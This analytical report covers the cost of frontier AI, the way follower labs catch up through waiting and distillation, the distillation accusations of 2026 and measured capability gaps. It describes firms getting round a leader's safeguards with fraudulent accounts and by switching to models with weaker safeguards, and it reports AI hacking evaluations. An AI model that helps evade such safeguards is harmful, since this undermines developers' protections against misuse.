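Getting the chips is the most expensive part. A one-gigawatt data center draws about as much power as a million American homes. It costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the construction time at about two years.

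A follower can rent compute by the hour instead of spending billions to build data centers, which makes it affordable for a small company. MiniMax gets all its research compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai gets most of its from outside suppliers. But renting works only if someone else has built the capacity and is allowed to rent it out. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy and how powerful those chips are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

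Leaders commit to spending far more than they need to for today's models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Much of this spending pays for answering customers, but spending on frontier training is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year, which offsets some of that growth, so the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train, its successor two years later would cost $1.2 billion.

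### The price of running a finished model

Using a model, by contrast, has become cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, the sciences and games such as chess. Over three years, that cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly in games, at seven- to tenfold.

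One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level first appears. At first it drops by two-thirds each quarter, a rate that would cut it 75-fold over a full year. Two years later it is falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra for a short time, until competition and better technology push the price down. A government that only wants to run a model can therefore save a lot of money by waiting even three months.

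Other researchers get different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year and cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with their investors' money, so subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another reader pointed out that a business also pays for retries and for a person to check the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly. Both objections are reasonable, but a subsidy could hardly account for most of a 725-fold drop.

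The 13-fold yearly drop that Roodman and Bye measured is in the cost of getting an answer from an existing model, not the cost of building one. A developer can lower the cost of answers by spending more on training. For example, it can train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text than it otherwise would. GPT-5.6 Luna answers for a small fraction of a cent because OpenAI had already paid for years of research and for earlier, larger models. A rival that wants to build a similar model has to pay for that knowledge or get it some other way.

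### How much a follower gains by waiting

Training a model of a given capability gets cheaper over time because researchers find more efficient methods. A follower could therefore save money just by starting later. The savings depend on how quickly the compute needed for that capability falls.

Suppose the compute needed to match the leader's model falls threefold a year. After *t* years, a follower needs 1/3^*t* of the compute the leader used. A follower that waits seven months, or 0.58 of a year, needs a little over half as much, because 3^0.58 is about 1.9. A follower with only a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait 2.1 years, because that is when 3^*t* reaches 10.

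The threefold rate is an assumption, so this section considers two faster ones. A follower with a fixed budget also benefits from cheaper chips. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year makes the cost fall about 4.5-fold a year. The 13-fold rate is surely too fast, since it describes the price of running models, but it shows what would happen if training costs fell as quickly.

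| Assumed fall in cost per year | Saving after 4 months | Saving after 7 months | Wait needed to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (better methods only) | 1.4 times cheaper | 1.9 times cheaper | 25 months |
| 4.5-fold (better methods and cheaper chips) | 1.7 times cheaper | 2.4 times cheaper | 18 months |
| 13-fold (the rate for running models) | 2.4 times cheaper | 4.5 times cheaper | 11 months |

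The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A follower could make up a tenfold shortfall in four months by waiting alone only if the cost of a fixed capability fell a thousandfold a year. Even over seven months, the cost would have to fall more than fiftyfold a year.

A tenfold shortfall in compute is realistic for some followers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A follower can partly make up for this by concentrating its chips on fewer projects, so the gap may be smaller for its most important training run. Richer followers such as Alibaba may have more compute than MiniMax.

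DeepSeek's R1 shows the same pattern in a single model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and, much more speculatively, that training OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out four months after the first version of o1. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, it is fairer to count from GPT-4o's release in May 2024, eight months before R1. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an eight-month wait would halve it, leaving a fivefold difference that the wait doesn't explain.

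The leader also keeps scaling up its training runs, so a follower that only waited would fall further behind. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the leader's newest run is about 2.6 times larger after seven months, while the capability the follower was waiting for has become only 1.9 times cheaper.

Followers that trail by months with a tenth of the leader's compute must therefore be benefiting from more than waiting. They may have better methods of their own, or more chips than outsiders know about. They may also be learning from the leader, for example through distillation.

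### Who pays

Horowitz expected commercial customers to pay for most of AI, and they do pay for a large part of it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss. The followers earn far less. Fortune (2026) reported in April that MiniMax took in $79 million in 2025, 70 percent of it from abroad, and made an adjusted net loss of $250 million. Z.ai took in about $105 million that year. For both companies, 2025 revenue was only about half of their most recently disclosed annual spending on research compute. Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $4.5 billion, was slightly more than its research compute bill.

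Investors cover the difference, and they are also betting on future growth. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's account. But *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Anthropic warns in its filing that much of its revenue doesn't come from long-term contracts. The leader therefore depends on customers who can leave if a follower offers something nearly as good for less. Some already use the followers' models. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, were all Chinese.

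Other lines of business also help pay for AI chips. High-Flyer's trading business helped pay for DeepSeek's machines. The biggest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier AI. A country with a large computing industry therefore has computing power in reserve. Its cloud companies could rent more of their chips to a frontier developer, or its government could require them to, as governments have taken over merchant ships in wartime.

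Governments pay a smaller share of the cost of frontier AI than they did for aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. Public money would make the most difference where private money can't buy what a developer needs. For example, a state whose companies can't import the best chips might pay for domestic chip factories that would lose money for years, which investors looking for a quick return wouldn't fund.

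### Where this places AI in Horowitz's scheme

How much a rival must spend on AI depends on whether it wants to lead, follow or just run a model. The total cost of leading is comparable to that of aircraft carriers, and the cost of each new generation of models is still rising. Unlike a carrier, a frontier model has paying customers, so a country can have a leading developer without government funding.

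Commercial demand has encouraged Chinese companies to copy the technology, as Horowitz expected, but it also rewards whoever is ahead. Anthropic earned more than 200 times as much in three months of 2026 as MiniMax did in all of 2025, and it can put that money into the next model. Railways didn't reward the leader in this way, because Prussia's rivals could build their own lines and earn fares from them.

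Building a model some months behind the leader takes a moderate amount of money. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, about 1 percent of the price of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, and many governments could afford as much. That amount would only let them follow, and only if they had a leader to learn from and chips to rent.

Running a model costs the least, though a ministry with thousands of AI agents working all day would still have a large bill, and a model like Kimi K3 needs chips that some countries can't freely buy. Where chips are available, cost will stop very few states. In Horowitz's scheme, how quickly those states adopt AI then depends on how much they have to reorganize to use it. If they need little reorganization, the scheme predicts the fastest spread, though Horowitz had no historical case of this. If they need a lot, AI could spread more the way suicide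 terrorism did, quickly among young, flexible organizations and slowly among the large, established ones that run most governments and armies.

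## How followers learn from leaders

Besides waiting for training to get cheaper, a follower can read the leader's research, see from the leader's products that something is possible, or hire the leader's staff. It can also download weights, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the leader's secrets.

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI proposes that a route can narrow the gap only if it helps developers with little compute much more than developers with a lot. If a new training method makes everyone's chips twice as productive, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. How much a route helps the leader therefore matters as much as how much it helps the follower.

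A follower could also try to out-invent the leader, and a shortage of compute encourages this. DeepSeek's engineers devised a design that uses less memory for long texts (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute (GRPO). But Epoch AI expects the leaders to innovate at least as fast, because researchers need compute to test ideas and the leaders have more of it. Some inventions also give bigger gains in bigger training runs. One is the Transformer, the Google design behind most modern language models.

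### Papers, proof and people

Published research gives a follower the idea and some of the details. The follower must still find out which details matter, and the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that this requires running its own experiments. It must then carry out its own training run. If that run takes three months, even a company that understood a rival's method perfectly on the day of release would finish three months later, while the leader kept advancing.

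Leaders gain at least as much from this exchange as followers do. American leaders disclose little about their best models, while Chinese developers often explain their methods. Anthropic's researchers can read about MLA as easily as MiniMax's can, and Anthropic has far more chips to use it on.

Sometimes a follower learns only that a thing can be done. It still has to build everything itself, but it no longer has to wonder whether the approach is worth the money. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1,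 some using several times less compute.

Knowing that something is possible helps followers more than leaders, since leaders usually find out first. A leader can still learn from a follower that something can be done for less money, as many did from DeepSeek. Epoch AI doubts that all these spillovers together could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

A researcher who changes jobs brings the tacit knowledge that the Gillis think spies can't easily steal, such as which promising experiments failed. The new employer still has to supply the chips, the data and the colleagues. On balance, hiring probably favours the leader. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI, but many more have left universities for the richest companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that the leaders' higher salaries are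 part of the reason.

### Downloaded and stolen weights

A follower that downloads open weights gets a finished model that it can run or train further. This costs far less than starting from nothing, but the follower doesn't get the experience of building the model. Since the American leaders keep their best weights private, the model usually comes from another follower.

Leaders can download open weights too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. China's commerce ministry goes further and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (CNA, 2026). The ministry had a motive to say this, because the White House had accused a Chinese company of the same thing days earlier.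 Whether or not the ministry is right, open weights don't meet Epoch AI's condition very well, because everyone can use them.

A follower that stole the leader's best model could run it and use it to train other models. Stolen code and training recipes would help more with building the next model, but they would not include the engineers' tacit knowledge. The leader gets nothing comparable from a rival that already gives its weights away.

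CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American officials have accused China of economic espionage for decades. But the main accusations of 2026 are about distillation, which a follower can do using only the text that a model sends to its users.

### How distillation works

In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and everything else 0.02. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, training adjusts the student to reduce

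−Σ *p* log *q*

summed over all possible tokens. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Tuesday.

A company that sells access to its model doesn't normally reveal all these probabilities. The user sees only "Canberra", so a rival can train its student only to reduce −log *q*(Canberra). In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. Developers also constantly train on text written by their own models.

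AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small, public case from November 2024, which Reuters found in a review of Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. In this kind of training, the student model learns to predict the teacher's answers the same way it learned to predict ordinary text in pretraining.

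A commercial developer does the same with many more questions. It picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and writes thousands of tasks that need it. It sends them to the teacher, runs the returned code to see whether it works, and throws away the failures. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a developer can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

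The most valuable outputs show the teacher's reasoning, because a student can imitate the steps as well as the conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore hide or summarize their models' reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. Distillation can fail even with good data. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

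### Why a follower still needs reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a student model to imitate another model's answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains the student on its own attempts, and it works best with attempts by the current version of the student, which researchers call "on-policy" data. A teacher model's solution may rely on steps the student would almost never take, and it contains none of the mistakes the student needs to stop making.

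A follower can't avoid the work of reinforcement learning by collecting Claude's solutions. It must generate enormous numbers of attempts with its own model, and according to Interconnects, this step uses most of the compute. It also needs a large, varied set of tasks and software that can check the attempts without being fooled by the model.

A teacher model can still help a student that learns from its own attempts, by writing tasks, grading answers and providing solutions to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and describes distillers using Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks. A model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Imitating some of the teacher's solutions first can get it past that point.

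A follower can also train a model to reason without distilling a foreign one. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by applying reinforcement learning alone to a pretrained model. This was less efficient and the model wrote rather oddly, but it learned to reason. A developer can also have its model try each problem many times and train on the best attempts, or pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do through firms such as Scale and Surge. These methods cost more than distillation, which is probably why followers prefer to distill.

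### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up. Its clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as a teacher for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows scores on AIME (a difficult American school mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (the science test). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

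| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student comes fairly close to its teacher, R1. The difference in size between them is larger than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in all. The smallest student still does well on MATH, but its AIME score is almost two-thirds lower than R1's. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it does only a little better than guessing.

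How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. Epoch AI finds a difference that large suspicious, so it looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Its developers had also made other improvements, so distillation can account for at most a sixfold saving. In another case, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

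These cases show different kinds of savings, since one model used less text and the other had fewer parameters. Epoch AI concludes only that distillation can probably make training several times more efficient. Its "weak" guess is that this makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A rival that wants one narrow skill can save much more.

Combining this guess with the savings from waiting helps explain the followers' position. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a quarter, a tenfold shortfall becomes 2.5-fold. If the follower also waits seven months while the compute needed falls threefold a year, the shortfall drops to about 1.3-fold, which a company could cover by concentrating its chips on one project. This calculation is optimistic because the two savings overlap, since better training data is one of the reasons methods improve. The follower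 would also only reach the level the leader had seven months earlier.

### What the accusers say, and what the accused reply

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in a letter to American lawmakers, as ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports. In September, Anthropic published much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

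| Accused company | Exchanges alleged by June | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

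The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers and accounts opened under false identities. It also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some of the requests contained confidential material from Chinese companies, and one user who appeared to belong to the Chinese military was analysing surveillance footage.

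On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure excludes the cost of the data it got by distillation. They also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they don't say it directed them.

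The exchange counts are all accusations by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check them against its records. Anthropic also uses the counts to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported, reasoning that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. Lambert draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a company that can't buy enough chips can benefit from someone else's by paying for a model's answers. Both may be right, because the follower needs fewer chips to produce the data but still needs chips to train on it.

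Most of the accused companies have said nothing in public, and none of the six answered The Next Web's request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the article appeared.

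On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the most specific reply, from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. He noted that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and added sarcastically: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." K3 can't have gained most of its capabilities from Fable in that time, but Moonshot could have added a final round of training on Fable's answers, or used older Claude models much earlier. Anthropic's September account better supports the second possibility. It reports that Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai.

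Reuters has evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on Anthropic. For its November review, reporters read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Beijing encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into manufacturing, though the government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

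These documents show that the practice is common and often open. They provide little evidence of how much the best Chinese models have benefited from it, because much of the work they describe is on small models for particular uses. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers doing the same, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The researchers wanted specialized models that could run locally on modest hardware.

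Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

### Is distillation what keeps followers close?

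The three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Others worried about distillation make weaker claims. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress.

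The best evidence on this side is how hard the companies seem to work for the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. This effort shows that the companies find the data useful. But they would also work this hard if the data were merely cheaper than the alternatives, so their effort doesn't show that they would fall far behind without it.

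Lambert thinks distillation helps but isn't crucial. In response to the February figures, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That many tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion of this kind. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

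The September figures weaken that part of Lambert's case. If they are right, DeepSeek made 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February. If exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that could be repeated text. His stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and the Chinese companies' published research shows that they are very good at it. Two people familiar with Chinese developers likewise told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

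Lambert also argues that a student model can surpass its teacher. He believes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. If so, a follower that relies on distillation may still be able to overtake the leader.

On the whole, the evidence fits Epoch AI's middle position better than either extreme. Distillation probably saves followers a lot of compute and time, but they could replace much of what it provides by spending more, and they still have to do their own reinforcement learning.

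Benchmark scores make the followers look close, but they can't show how the followers caught up, because a company could raise its scores by copying a teacher model, by using clever methods of its own, or by having more chips than outsiders realize. Distillation can also raise scores more than general ability, because a developer can collect a teacher's answers to the kinds of problems the tests contain. Lambert adds that Chinese companies, which need the attention, approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Kratsios worded his April White House memo carefully, saying that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

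If Moonshot and DeepSeek did pass customers' questions to Claude, some of the answers that impressed Kimi's users came from Claude. A tester can avoid this problem by running the downloaded weights, but measuring how much distillation contributes would require seeing what happens to a follower that loses access to its teacher.

### What withholding the strongest models does

Anthropic has come close to running that test. It doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, and it reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. If Chinese companies still reach the same abilities after their usual delay, distillation can't be essential to their progress. According to Lawfare, Anthropic argued in its June letter that distilling its public models would help them reach those abilities sooner. So even Anthropic doesn't think that withholding a model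 fully prevents rivals from matching it.

Developers use unreleased models to write training data for the models they sell, so some of a withheld model's skill reaches the public in a later product, where rivals can collect it. Rivals can also turn to other models. Z.ai tried to harvest Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because, Anthropic says, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Withholding a model can therefore delay distillers, but not for long if the leader's competitors sell something nearly as good.

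Withholding a model does less to block the other routes. Researchers can still publish, although the leaders already reveal little. A company that announces what its secret model can do still tells rivals that those capabilities are possible, and its employees can still take what they know to a new job. Withholding hardly changes what rivals can download, because the leaders' best weights weren't public anyway. Theft becomes more attractive, since a withheld model is worth more to a rival that has no other way to learn from it.

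Guarding against distillation also loses the leader sales. Lambert doubted in February that any leading company would risk giving up selling access to developers. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a milder version of the problem, that every check on misuse makes a product harder for honest customers to use. The three agencies suggest that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, but The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers.

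## How far behind the followers are

Outsiders can't compare a model that Anthropic withholds with a follower's, so any published figure for the capability gap leaves that model out. The gap also has several definitions, which can give different results for the same two companies.

### Defining the gap

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current best score. Let *L*(*t*) be the best score any leader's model has reached by date *t*, and *F*(*t*) the follower's best score. The backward-looking gap is then *t* − *s*, where *s* is the date on which the leader's score first reached *F*(*t*). The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, or the smallest *u* for which *F*(*t* + *u*) is at least *L*(*t*). The backward-looking gap can be calculated from past scores, but the forward-looking gap has to be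 forecast.

A follower's lag can be measured as the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, or as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The two differ whenever the companies improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader has 160 points on an index and gains 18 a year, while the follower has 154 and gains 12. The leader passed 154 points four months ago, but the follower needs six months to reach 160.

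A gap in points can also change while the gap in months stays the same. Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's scores four months later. If the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower trails by 5 points. If the leader speeds up to 24 points a year, the gap will grow to 8 points over the next four months, though the follower will still be four months behind.

Even a gap in days depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked for the first closed model to match each major open-weight release on an index of test scores. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had been on sale for 64 days when Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 2026. Moonshot had begun selling access on October 23, which would make the gap 52 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better.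 A follower falls one day further behind every day until its next release, so the gap at launch is smaller than the average gap until that next release.

Dating a model from its announcement understates the lead. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A very strong unreleased model widens the gap in points and the forward-looking gap, but it doesn't affect the backward-looking gap while the follower is far below its level. Followers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could hide about another month of their lead.

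### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that each AI model has a general ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests.

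On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last date on which the leading American model was no more than a point ahead of it. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

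Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models for January 1 to May 28, 2026. Comparing open with closed models is now almost the same as comparing Chinese with US models, because most leading Chinese models are open, but this was less true in 2024, when Meta had some of the best open models. The gap averaged 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If it had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would have been six months.

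The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds somewhat longer gaps in its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found a gap of about seven months in understanding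 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals had come out within the previous seven weeks, so K3 appeared to have almost caught up.

scaling01 objects that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or work as an agent, and that none covers hacking, biology or long documents. On the popular Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 was about a month and a half behind. But agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of that index, which scaling01 therefore regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On Raschka's chart, which uses a different index from Artificial Analysis, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came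 out.

The figure from Epoch AI's index is uncertain. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On the scores Epoch AI published in May, the bottom of that range roughly matches GPT-5.2, released seven months before K3, and the top matches GPT-5.5, released less than three months before K3.

The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, tested K3's hacking skills together and published the results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But K3 never reached the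 most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while two released American models finished it in six and seven. The network had no human defenders, so finishing the attack shows only that a model could break into a small, poorly protected company.

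In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire interprets these results as a gap of about six months. UK AISI and CAISI don't convert them into months themselves. His estimate is plausible, but the institutes call their results preliminary and base their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### Why the figures disagree

K3's figures vary in large part because the benchmarks test different things. Long tasks tend to produce wider gaps than short ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short hacking exercises, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on The Last Ones, a longer test. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. It also can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

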